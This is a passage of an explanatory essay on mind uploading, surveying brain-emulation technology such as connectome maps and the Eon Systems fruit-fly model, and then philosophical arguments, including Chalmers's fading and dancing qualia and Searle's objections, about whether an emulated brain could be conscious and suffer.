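# Mind uploading and the possibility that simulated consciousness could suffer indefinitely

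## What a brain emulation is and how far the technology has come

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a person's brain and running a computer program that works as that brain did. Nobody has uploaded a human, or even a mouse. Philosophers discuss the idea because such a program might have experiences, and neuroscientists because laboratories can now carry out rough versions of the process on very small animals.

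Suppose that a woman with a terminal illness signs a contract with a company. When she dies, the company preserves her brain. Some decades later, when the equipment exists, it slices and images the tissue, builds a model from the images and starts the model on its own servers. The program's replies give her name, describe the kitchen she grew up in and ask for her son. One of them is that she is frightened. The company's staff can pause the program, copy it, speed it up, cut off its camera and microphone, or forget about it while the servers stay on. Is anyone there to be frightened? If so, how bad could things get for her, how long could they go on, and who could stop them? Death eventually ends whatever a person goes through in a human body, and it is not obvious that anything would do the same for the program. (Whether the woman herself would be the one living through it is a separate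 puzzle.)

The standard term for such a program is a whole brain emulation, or emulation for short. Uploading means making an emulation of a particular person, with the aim or hope that the person continues in it. The company is the operator, meaning whoever controls the hardware and software the emulation runs on. A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. The valence of an experience is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. Suffering is unpleasant experience that we have at least some moral reason not to cause. It differs from pain, since grief can be suffering without bodily pain and a runner may welcome sore legs. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

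### Copying a brain and copying its behaviour

The usual definition of emulation goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses the same definition. A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. It is an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same causal processes as the brain, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

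A chatbot trained on a dead person's messages is not an emulation, however well it imitates them. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions. If a friend asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely produce something plausible and false, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the physical trace of the memory, or would report that there was none. If the woman on the server were a chatbot, her complaint of fear would come from patterns in her old messages, while an emulation's would come from a working copy of whatever made her complain when she was alive.

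A brain simulation can match the human brain in size without being an emulation. Lu and colleagues have run a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips also used to train AI models). They took the density of neurons and the likelihood of connections from brain scans, for cubes of tissue 3 millimetres across. They then generated the individual connections from those statistics, so the model does not reproduce the wiring of any particular person's brain.

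### Scan, model, run

Making an emulation takes three steps, and the first, scanning, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then proofread the tracing to correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

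On a computer, a connectome is a very large table of numbers. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains that each entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> counts the synapses (contact points) from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The entry can also carry a minus sign to show that neuron *j* inhibits the neurons it contacts. The table omits how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how excitable each cell is. Modellers must estimate these from recordings of living brains or guess them.

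The second step turns the table into equations. The simplest version in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats a cell as a store of electrical charge with a slow leak:

τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*<sub>rest</sub>) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

Here *u* is the cell's voltage, *u*<sub>rest</sub> the voltage it drifts back to, *I* the current from other cells, *R* the cell's resistance and τ a constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and *u* drops back. The spike then raises or lowers the voltage of each downstream neuron in proportion to its entry in the table.

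In the third step, a computer solves the equations in increments of time, typically a tenth of a millisecond each. The emulation also needs a body, either robotic or simulated, to supply sensory signals and carry out movements.

The amount of computation an emulation needs depends on how much detail it includes. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, takes a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can add more detail by splitting each neuron into compartments, so that its branches can do some processing of their own, and by including neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The most detailed simulations model individual atoms. They cover a few microseconds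 at best, while the channels they depict take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to simulate even a single neuron atom by atom for a useful length of time.

Nobody knows how detailed a brain emulation needs to be. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping at MIT, says that neuroscientists have not agreed on what "good enough" means. The 2008 roadmap put the computing power needed for a human brain anywhere from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The supercomputer El Capitan manages about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is more than a thousand times the low figure, but the high figure is more than 500 billion times what El Capitan can do. Any confident date for human uploading therefore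 relies on a guess about how much detail is needed.

### From worm to human

The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, describe the state of the technology in 2025. The computing row assumes fairly simple neuron models, from integrate-and-fire to five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley.

| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | about 140,000 in the brain | about 70 million | 86 billion |
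| Largest detailed wiring map | about ten nervous systems | whole brain and nerve cord | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |
| Data from a full scan at 10 nanometres | 4–12 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
| Best live recording | about half the neurons, in 16-minute sessions | whole brain 28 times a second, without separating every cell | about 1 million neurons, twice a second | up to about 100 neurons from one probe, for 10–20 minutes |
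| Computing needed to run a model | one GPU | one GPU | small GPU cluster | one of the largest AI clusters |

Computing looks like the easiest requirement in the table to meet, with some caveats. Lu's human-sized model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so one simulated day would take two to four months. Moving data between chips limits such models more than raw speed does. The table's estimates also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulated human running on only that much computing power could not form new memories.

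Scanning is much further behind. At current speeds, imaging one human brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Proofreading may be a bigger obstacle. In the human sample, experts spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron and had finished 104 when they released the data. At that pace, 86 billion neurons would take some 150 million working years. Software is quickly reducing the cost of a finished neuron, which fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and more tangled than a fish larva's. For the mouse, the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years.

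Recording neural activity is the part of the problem that more money may not solve. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Electrodes reach deeper but sample few cells. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, anyone building a human emulation will have to infer what each neuron does from its shape and chemistry after death.

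The evidence on whether that can work is mixed. In the mouse cortex, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so a modeller could estimate one from the other. In the worm, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the rest, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because some are carried by chemicals released outside the synapses. Biologists have had a wiring map of this worm since 1986, and an open project to simulate it has run since 2011. One of the most advanced models, from 2024, includes 136 of the 300 neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Davy Deng, another doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes from this record that wiring alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. That seems fair for the worm,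 but most of the worm's neurons appear not to fire spikes, which is unusual, and wiring has been a better guide in the fly.

### The fly that Eon built

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology company, made the announcement in a post titled *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Two days later the company published a more sober technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the work as combining parts that other groups had already published.

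The fly brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Eon Systems, in which Shiu holds shares, gives its size as about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, count just over 127,400 proofread neurons in the 2024 version. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses in the connectome multiplied by one constant for the entire brain. Whether the connection is positive or negative is inferred from the chemical that the sending neuron releases. Shiu's team fitted only the constant, setting it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the feeding tube reached about 80% of its maximum rate.

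Eon then connected this brain to a published simulation of a fly's body, which has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar underfoot activates taste cells, and virtual dust activates touch cells in the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and then the software reads the activity of a handful of neurons whose roles biologists know, such as two involved in turning and one in walking forward. It converts this activity into commands for the body's direction and speed. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, the sensory input changes, and the loop starts again.

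Much of the most lifelike behavior in the video comes from outside the connectome. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect outputs such as turning speed. The model uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. It has a visual system, but the company calls the activity there somewhat "decorative", since it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The brain model also has no background activity, so unlike a living brain, it is silent without input.

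Andregg also wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches a narrower result from Shiu's 2024 work, in which the brain model, with no body attached, got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Those predictions were mainly about the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The result is striking for a model with one adjustable number, and it is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information in an animal whose behaviour is largely inborn. The figure does not cover the other 100 or more behaviours that researchers have catalogued in adult flies.

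An experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington seems to weaken the video as evidence. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how the group attached a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination until the network could make the fly walk, even though worms have no legs. If training can produce a convincing walk from the wrong animal's brain, then a convincing walk is poor evidence that a simulation contains the right one. A reviewer of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, for the journal *eLife* called Eon's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. Eon is more careful in its technical account than in its announcement, and warns there against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

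### The male fly map

Six months later, researchers had better data for emulation. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, maps the full wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), lists 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Writing for Google, one of the partners, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report 125 million connections in *A connectomics milestone* and describe the map as the largest of any brain so far by number of neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

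The addition of the nerve cord is useful for simulating a fly. Like the spinal cord in vertebrates, it carries commands to the muscles and signals back from the body, and Eon had to fill in this part by hand. But like other maps made with electron microscopes, the map shows little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is, and it doesn't record how the fly's neurons behaved when it was alive. Januszewski and Jain mention a preliminary dataset that pairs activity and wiring from the same young zebrafish, which is probably closer to what emulation needs than another fly map would be. They write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

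Even so, within days engineers had trained the map to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported, and some onlookers worried that others were tormenting it. Mineault examined the code behind the demonstrations where it was public and found that most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which the fly seems to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, admitted that it had learned a single track and made little use of what was on the screen. In others, a flexible learning program added on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the performance. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, which is hard to dispute under the definition of emulation above. Even Eon's model, the most serious of these attempts, copies the wiring but little else that makes a fly act as it does.

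### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked 312 neuroscientists about human brain emulation between August and October 2024. They asked the respondents to imagine a brain preserved perfectly by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at very low temperature. This method keeps the brain's structure but stops all activity.

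The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. For a working emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, the median was 40% if modellers had only the preserved structure and recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from that animal's own brain cells. If Zanichelli and colleagues are right that full recordings of a human brain will never be possible, the 40% figure is the relevant one for a person.

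Neuroscientists' estimates of the chance of decoding memories clustered around 10% and around 75%, so the median does not represent a typical answer. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, which would support the higher estimates, but respondents did not agree on how detailed a scan would have to be. Self-rated expertise in memory made no significant difference to the decoding estimates.

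The median respondent thought there was an even chance of emulating the worm by 2045, the mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The range for a human was wide, from a 10% chance by 2075 to a 90% chance by 2200. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance of a human emulation ever existing below 10%.

These numbers deserve some caution. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received replies from 12% of the memory specialists they invited and 7% of the broader group. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation, although the invitations mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory. The answers also predate the fly results of 2026 and two years of rapid progress in AI, which is used to trace and proofread brain scans. These advances might justify earlier dates for scanning, but they would do less to settle the question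 that most divided the respondents, whether a dead brain's structure contains enough to bring back what the living brain knew.

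## The case that an emulated brain would be conscious

Suppose a preserved brain does hold enough information, and the company gets its emulation of the dying woman's brain to work. The emulation answers her son as she would have. He still can't tell from the conversation whether it has experiences, since a program that felt nothing could produce the same words. The main reason to think it does comes from functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. A clock can run on gears, quartz or falling water, and it is a clock because of how its parts drive one another. Functionalists think a system is in pain for the same kind of reason.

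The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives an exact account of what two such systems have in common. To describe a system's functional organisation, list its components, list the possible states of each, and write down the rules by which those states change. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the state of component *i*, and there are *n* components, each rule has the form:

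*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*+1) = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), …, *s*<sub>n</sub>(*t*), input(*t*))

Another rule gives the system's outputs. The equation for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fits this pattern because it gives a cell's next voltage from its present voltage and incoming current. The rules don't specify whether the parts are made of flesh or silicon. A physical object has the organisation if it divides into parts that actually affect one another as the rules require.

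An object's organisation depends on how finely one divides it. At a coarse grain the brain is just two hemispheres that exchange signals, which does little to distinguish it from other systems. Chalmers therefore picks a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to say and do, and thinks that for the brain the level of neurons is probably enough. Two systems with the same organisation at that grain, in matching states at the same moment, are functional isomorphs. The states have to match because a sleeping twin has the same organisation as a waking one but not the same experiences. In Chalmers's version of functionalism, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences.

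Many people find this absurd when they picture examples. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China, suitably organised, could act as a brain's neurons, and he thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. John Searle made a similar point with water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as strange for a hundred billion cells to produce a mind, yet they do. Comparing these intuitions does little to settle the question.

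### Bancroft's argument

In 2013 Tyler Bancroft gave a very simple argument for taking conscious emulations seriously. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes it, and it breaks down into these steps:

1. Consciousness is a property or product of the brain.
2. Brain cells, both neurons and others, do the brain's information processing together.
3. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can represent them as precisely as one likes.
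4. Computers can solve that mathematics.
5. So a computer can simulate a brain's activity as precisely as one likes.
6. So we must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious.

People who believe in souls will reject the first step, though most neuroscientists accept it. The fourth step would fail if neurons did something that no computer can calculate, but Chalmers sees little evidence of that. "As precisely as one likes" holds only in principle, since simulating even one neuron atom by atom looks out of reach.

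The larger problem is the move from the fifth step to the sixth. Rainstorms are physical too, but simulating one on a computer doesn't make anything wet. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) contrasts this with a simulated computer, which really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation, whereas being wet depends on water. The argument therefore needs a premise about whether consciousness is more like computing or more like wetness. Functionalism supplies it by holding that consciousness depends on organisation. If functionalism is true and the simulation copies the brain's organisation well enough, the simulated brain *would* be conscious, which is a much stronger conclusion than Bancroft's. Bancroft's more cautious conclusion follows for anyone who isn't certain that functionalism is false.

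Anders Sandberg, who helped originate the standard definition of emulation, lists functionalism among the assumptions that emulation relies on and suggests treating the project as an empirical test of them. The project would be a good way to find out whether computers can reproduce what neurons do, but it would reveal little about whether the result feels anything, because a faithful emulation would report having experiences whether or not it had them.

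Functionalism could also be false because consciousness depends on a physical process in neurons. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might come from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation that copied only which neurons fire, and when, would leave out the source of consciousness. Chalmers's first defence is that nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could produce experience, so there is no good reason to treat them differently. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but ignorance about both materials doesn't show that they are alike. Chalmers has better arguments, which start from imagined surgery on a brain.

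### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers argues by contradiction, starting from the assumption that silicon cannot support qualia. On that assumption, a robot could have exactly the same functional organisation as a man named Dave and feel nothing.

Suppose surgeons turn Dave into the robot one neuron at a time. They replace the first neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring cells into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back again. The surgeons then replace the neuron next door. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. They continue until no neurons remain. Since each chip does what the old neuron would have done, Dave goes on behaving and talking as he always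 would have.

Dave is at a basketball game the whole time, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache. By assumption, he has all of these experiences at the start and none at the end. They might vanish all at once when the surgeons replace a particular neuron. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and its position would be arbitrary. The surgeons could even replace that neuron a few molecules at a time, in which case replacing just a few molecules would end all of Dave's experiences.

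The other possibility is that the experiences fade. Halfway through, the patient, whom Chalmers renames Joe, sees a faint pink where Dave saw red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. But Joe still talks about the brilliant uniforms and complains that his head is throbbing. He isn't lying, and he is conscious and reasons exactly as well as Dave, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. Chalmers argues that conscious, rational beings aren't mistaken about their experiences in this way. If the experiences neither vanish suddenly nor fade, the robot at the end of the process still has them.

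In Searle's version of the surgery, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. If that could happen, an emulation might be in agony while chatting pleasantly with its family. Chalmers replies that the thought "I'm going blind" has to be somewhere in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the surgery, when Dave was thinking about basketball. This answer seems right, unless thoughts can occur independently of everything the brain is doing.

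Chalmers allows that consciousness might come in degrees. He objects to the case of Joe in particular, who has lost most of his experience but is sure he has all of it. For this reason, it isn't quite fair to compare his argument, as some critics do, to the old puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so that a single grain must be a heap too.

### Dancing qualia

Chalmers also tries to rule out the possibility that the robot is conscious but sees blue where Dave sees red. He imagines a series of versions of Dave, with 10 percent of his brain replaced, then 20 percent, and so on up to the complete robot. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. If the robot saw blue, two neighbours in the series would therefore have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in no more than a tenth of the brain.

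Surgeons now take the silicon circuit that makes the difference and install it in the first patient's head as a backup, next to the neurons whose job it copies. A switch connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. The patient looks at an apple and sees red. When someone flips the switch, the apple looks blue, or at least clearly different, and flipping it back restores the red. The colours "dance", but both circuits send the same signals, so the rest of the brain works the same way whichever one is connected. The patient therefore doesn't react or even think that something odd has happened. Chalmers considers it extremely implausible that a rational person, paying full attention, could miss a change like that.

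The switch is limited to a tenth of the brain because an opponent could say that replacing half at once would end one person and start another. Nobody would expect the new person to notice a change. Chalmers thinks that 20 or 25 percent might also be safe. However, a slight shift in a shade of red could pass unnoticed at every step, so the argument gives stronger support for very similar experiences than for identical ones.

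The argument has another gap because emulations may run much faster or slower than brains, and nobody could wire a circuit running a thousand times too fast into a working brain. Chalmers would run the test on a slowed-down copy instead. That leaves open only the possibility that a change of speed alters experience even though no other change to the material does. Chalmers calls this possibility arbitrary, and it would be an odd law of nature, but the test can't rule it out.

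Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley gave a more exact version in 2022, as part of a plan for preventing suffering in digital minds. Two systems are *nearby* if replacing no more than ten percent of one turns it into the other. A series of systems is *gradual* if each member is nearby the next, and *function-preserving* if the fine-grained functional organisation stays the same throughout. The series must start or end with a normally functioning human, meaning a conscious, rational adult without drugs, psychiatric disorders, cognitive impairments or implants that might interfere. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, as long as the laws of nature allow every system in the series. The argument then goes:

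1. A gradual, function-preserving series links a digital system *D* to a normally functioning human *H*.
2. *D* also functions normally as a thinking system.
3. If *D*'s experiences were very different from *H*'s, a normally functioning system somewhere in the series could undergo large changes in experience without noticing them.
4. It is implausible that a normally functioning system could do that.
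5. So, plausibly, if *D* is conscious, its experiences are similar to *H*'s.

Because of the "if" in the last line, the conclusion covers only what an emulation would feel if it feels anything. To answer someone who thinks it would feel nothing, one has to add Chalmers's point that experience could just as easily alternate between vivid and dim, a change that would be no easier to miss.

Saad and Bradley also deny that the argument proves functionalism. An antimatter copy of Dave could share his organisation, but antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact, so no series of brains made partly of each could connect the two. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the antimatter Dave would feel pleasure where Dave feels pain.

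### Could someone fail to notice?

Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is intact. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block thinks something is wrong with Joe too, since the processes he uses to examine his own experience are getting everything wrong. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by assuming that any system with the right functional organisation is healthy, and an opponent has no reason to grant that. In their 2026 working paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it reasonable to doubt what a patient reports midway through the replacements.

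Block's objection weakens the argument, but opponents must still accept that someone as strange as Joe could exist. Mogensen offers a way to reject functionalism without accepting this. Suppose that an experience is identical to a certain pattern of activity across a brain, as water is identical to H<sub>2</sub>O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it less and less clearly counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no clear answer to whether the statue is a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Likewise, halfway through the surgery there is no clear answer to whether the patient is having Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely isn't having a dimmer one, so this view doesn't require anyone to have faded experiences without noticing.

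This reply depends on two disputed assumptions. One is that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept. Mogensen has a good argument for this from evolution. Life developed from single cells to humans through very small changes, and it would be surprising if one of them had switched consciousness on.

The other assumption is harder to accept. The surgeons could replace all the neurons that handle vision before any others. If experience depends on living neurons, the patient would presumably lose his sight but keep his hearing, and would still insist that he could see. Like Joe, he would be wrong about his own experience. To avoid this result, Mogensen has to claim that the parts of a brain-wide pattern don't produce experiences of their own, so replacing the visual neurons doesn't remove just the visual part. Some philosophers think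 that conscious experience is a whole of this kind, but a critic of functionalism who thinks that sight comes from the visual areas alone can't use Mogensen's reply.

Mogensen also defends the sudden disappearance of experience that Chalmers dismissed. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as yellow until the words can no longer be read. Experience might likewise present the world just as vividly until whatever carries it fails. I find no contradiction in this view, but it requires a great deal to depend on the last few neurons.

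### Could a chip replace a neuron?

The surgery also requires chips that do everything a neuron does. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Block argue that no such chip is possible, and Pober and Schwitzgebel summarise their reasons. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. Its membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. Blood flow and the surrounding non-neuronal cells also affect how the neuron works. Some changes build up inside a cell for a long time before they affect its firing. Probably only another living neuron could match all of this. Pober and Schwitzgebel find the objection convincing, although they believe consciousness can exist in other materials.

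Chalmers's answer is that the principle covers only systems that share a brain's organisation. If silicon can't share that organisation, the principle remains true but doesn't apply to silicon, so the woman's son can't use it to work out whether the emulation on the server is conscious.

A chip in a living head has to absorb and release real nitric oxide, whereas an emulation can represent the gas and everything it affects with numbers. The objection is therefore stronger against the half-silicon patients than against a complete emulation, but the argument depends on those patients. Saad and Bradley's version applies only if the laws of nature allow every system in the series, and without the intermediate systems, nothing connects the emulation to a human whose experiences are known.

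A more practical problem is that an emulation may not be detailed enough. The fly model that Eon Systems used gives every neuron the same settings, so it is far from a functional isomorph. If an emulated human were also only approximate, neither of Chalmers's arguments would settle whether it was conscious. They wouldn't count against its being conscious either, since Chalmers claims that the same organisation is enough for the same experience, not that a slightly different organisation produces none.

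### From chips to software

In the surgery, a separate chip replaces each neuron, whereas an emulation normally uses one processor for many neurons. The processor fetches the numbers for one neuron from memory, calculates its next state, stores the result and moves on to another neuron. The system may later move those numbers to a different machine.

Chalmers gets from chips to software in two ways. In *Mind Uploading*, tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn to simulate them and then take over, sending the calculations to a computer by radio until the computer does all the work. In the 1995 paper, each neuron is replaced by a little person who follows that neuron's rules. The little people then take on one another's jobs, keeping written notes on the state of each component, until a single clerk does everything from a pile of notes, much as a processor works from its memory. Chalmers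 accepts that this system would have experiences if the notes kept the right causal organisation, though the clerk wouldn't share them.

Many people will see the clerk as a reason to reject the argument. A functionalist can also reject it at an earlier step, by denying that the clerk's notes have the same organisation as a brain. Schwitzgebel points out in his post *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that functionalism alone doesn't imply that a digital computer could be conscious by running the right program. Functionalism is the view that a system's organisation determines whether it is conscious. The conclusion about computers also requires the claims that this organisation is a kind of computation and that a digital computer can carry it out.

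*Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* explains that a complete functionalist theory has to specify which organisation consciousness requires and what a physical object must do to have that organisation. In *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness*, Derek Shiller proposes three requirements about the integrity of the parts that play the functional roles, and argues that current neural networks don't meet them. An emulated neuron that exists as scattered numbers in memory might not meet them either. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists another possible objection, that consciousness involves analogue computation, which a digital machine can imitate but not perform. Integrated information theory goes further, tying consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, whatever program it runs.

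Some of these worries might disappear if engineers built a machine with a separate physical unit for every neuron. Such a machine would be much closer to the robot in Chalmers's story than a rack of ordinary processors is. Two companies could then run the same scan of a woman on different hardware, and a functionalist might have reason to think only one copy was conscious.

### The Copernican argument

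Pober and Schwitzgebel think that philosophers have spent too much time on copies of human brains. Their own argument, which Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, reported for the University of California, Riverside, on 10 June 2026, is about aliens. It has three premises:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates, meaning the physical materials that make them up.
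3. Some of these species with different substrates are conscious.

A species is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. A thousand such species would be only one for every billion galaxies, and in one survey scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. If some of these species are conscious and made of substantially different materials from us, then consciousness is possible in those materials.

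The second premise comes from chemistry. Life on Earth uses a set of twenty amino acids, and researchers have found thousands of other sets that are about as good by certain measures. In sulphuric acid, which forms clouds on Venus, silicon could play some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen play in life on Earth. Silicon almost certainly couldn't replace carbon as the backbone of large molecules, so silicon-based life is unlikely, but life elsewhere could still have a very different chemistry from ours.

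The third premise applies Copernican reasoning to minds. Astronomers assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that Earth doesn't occupy a special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume that, among behaviourally sophisticated beings, humans are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness. If only 2 percent of such species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 percent were, there would be at least 200 conscious species, and it would be another coincidence if all of them had Earth's chemistry.

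The appeal to luck is open to challenge. Only a conscious being can wonder why it is conscious, so anyone who asks will belong to a conscious species, however rare such species are. Similarly, people don't infer from living on a habitable planet that most planets are habitable. Pober and Schwitzgebel sensibly present their principle only as a default that evidence could overturn, but the comparison with planets suggests that the default is weaker than it looks.

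Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a computer could be conscious, because an alien with silicon in its proteins is still alive. Biological naturalists, who think that consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that digital computers lack, could accept that all 200 alien species are conscious and still deny that the woman's emulation feels anything. The two authors disagree about computers. According to Sanford, Pober doesn't think we should assume that today's hardware can support consciousness, while Schwitzgebel finds it hard to justify excluding a system just because it is made of silicon.

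They do agree that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very close to human biology. An emulation might therefore be conscious without feeling what the original person would have felt. It would say it was frightened because the woman would have said so, but its actual experience might be better or worse than fear.

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober also make an exception to the Copernican default for systems that people have designed to mimic the superficial features associated with consciousness. A chatbot trained on the woman's messages would clearly fall under the exception, but a faithful emulation shouldn't, since it copies the causes of her behaviour. If engineers filled the gaps in a poor scan by adjusting the model until it sounded like her, however, the result would be closer to a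 mimic, and her son would have less reason to believe it when it said it was afraid.

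## The case that a simulated brain would feel nothing

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think the son shouldn't believe the program even if the scan is perfect. They think software on an ordinary computer could reproduce everything that made his mother talk and act as she did without feeling fear or anything else. If they are right, nothing an operator did to the program could make it suffer. Their reasons differ, though, and some wouldn't apply to an emulation on other hardware.

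### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The point that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet goes back to Searle, who made it in 1980. Applied to emulation, his argument goes:

1. Simulating a physical process on a computer doesn't reproduce its physical effects.
2. Consciousness is a physical effect of what happens in a brain, as wetness is an effect of rain.
3. So simulating a brain on a computer doesn't produce consciousness.

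Searle also imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers might be perfect, but the person understands none of them. He concluded that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding, and that a mind also needs the causal powers of a brain.

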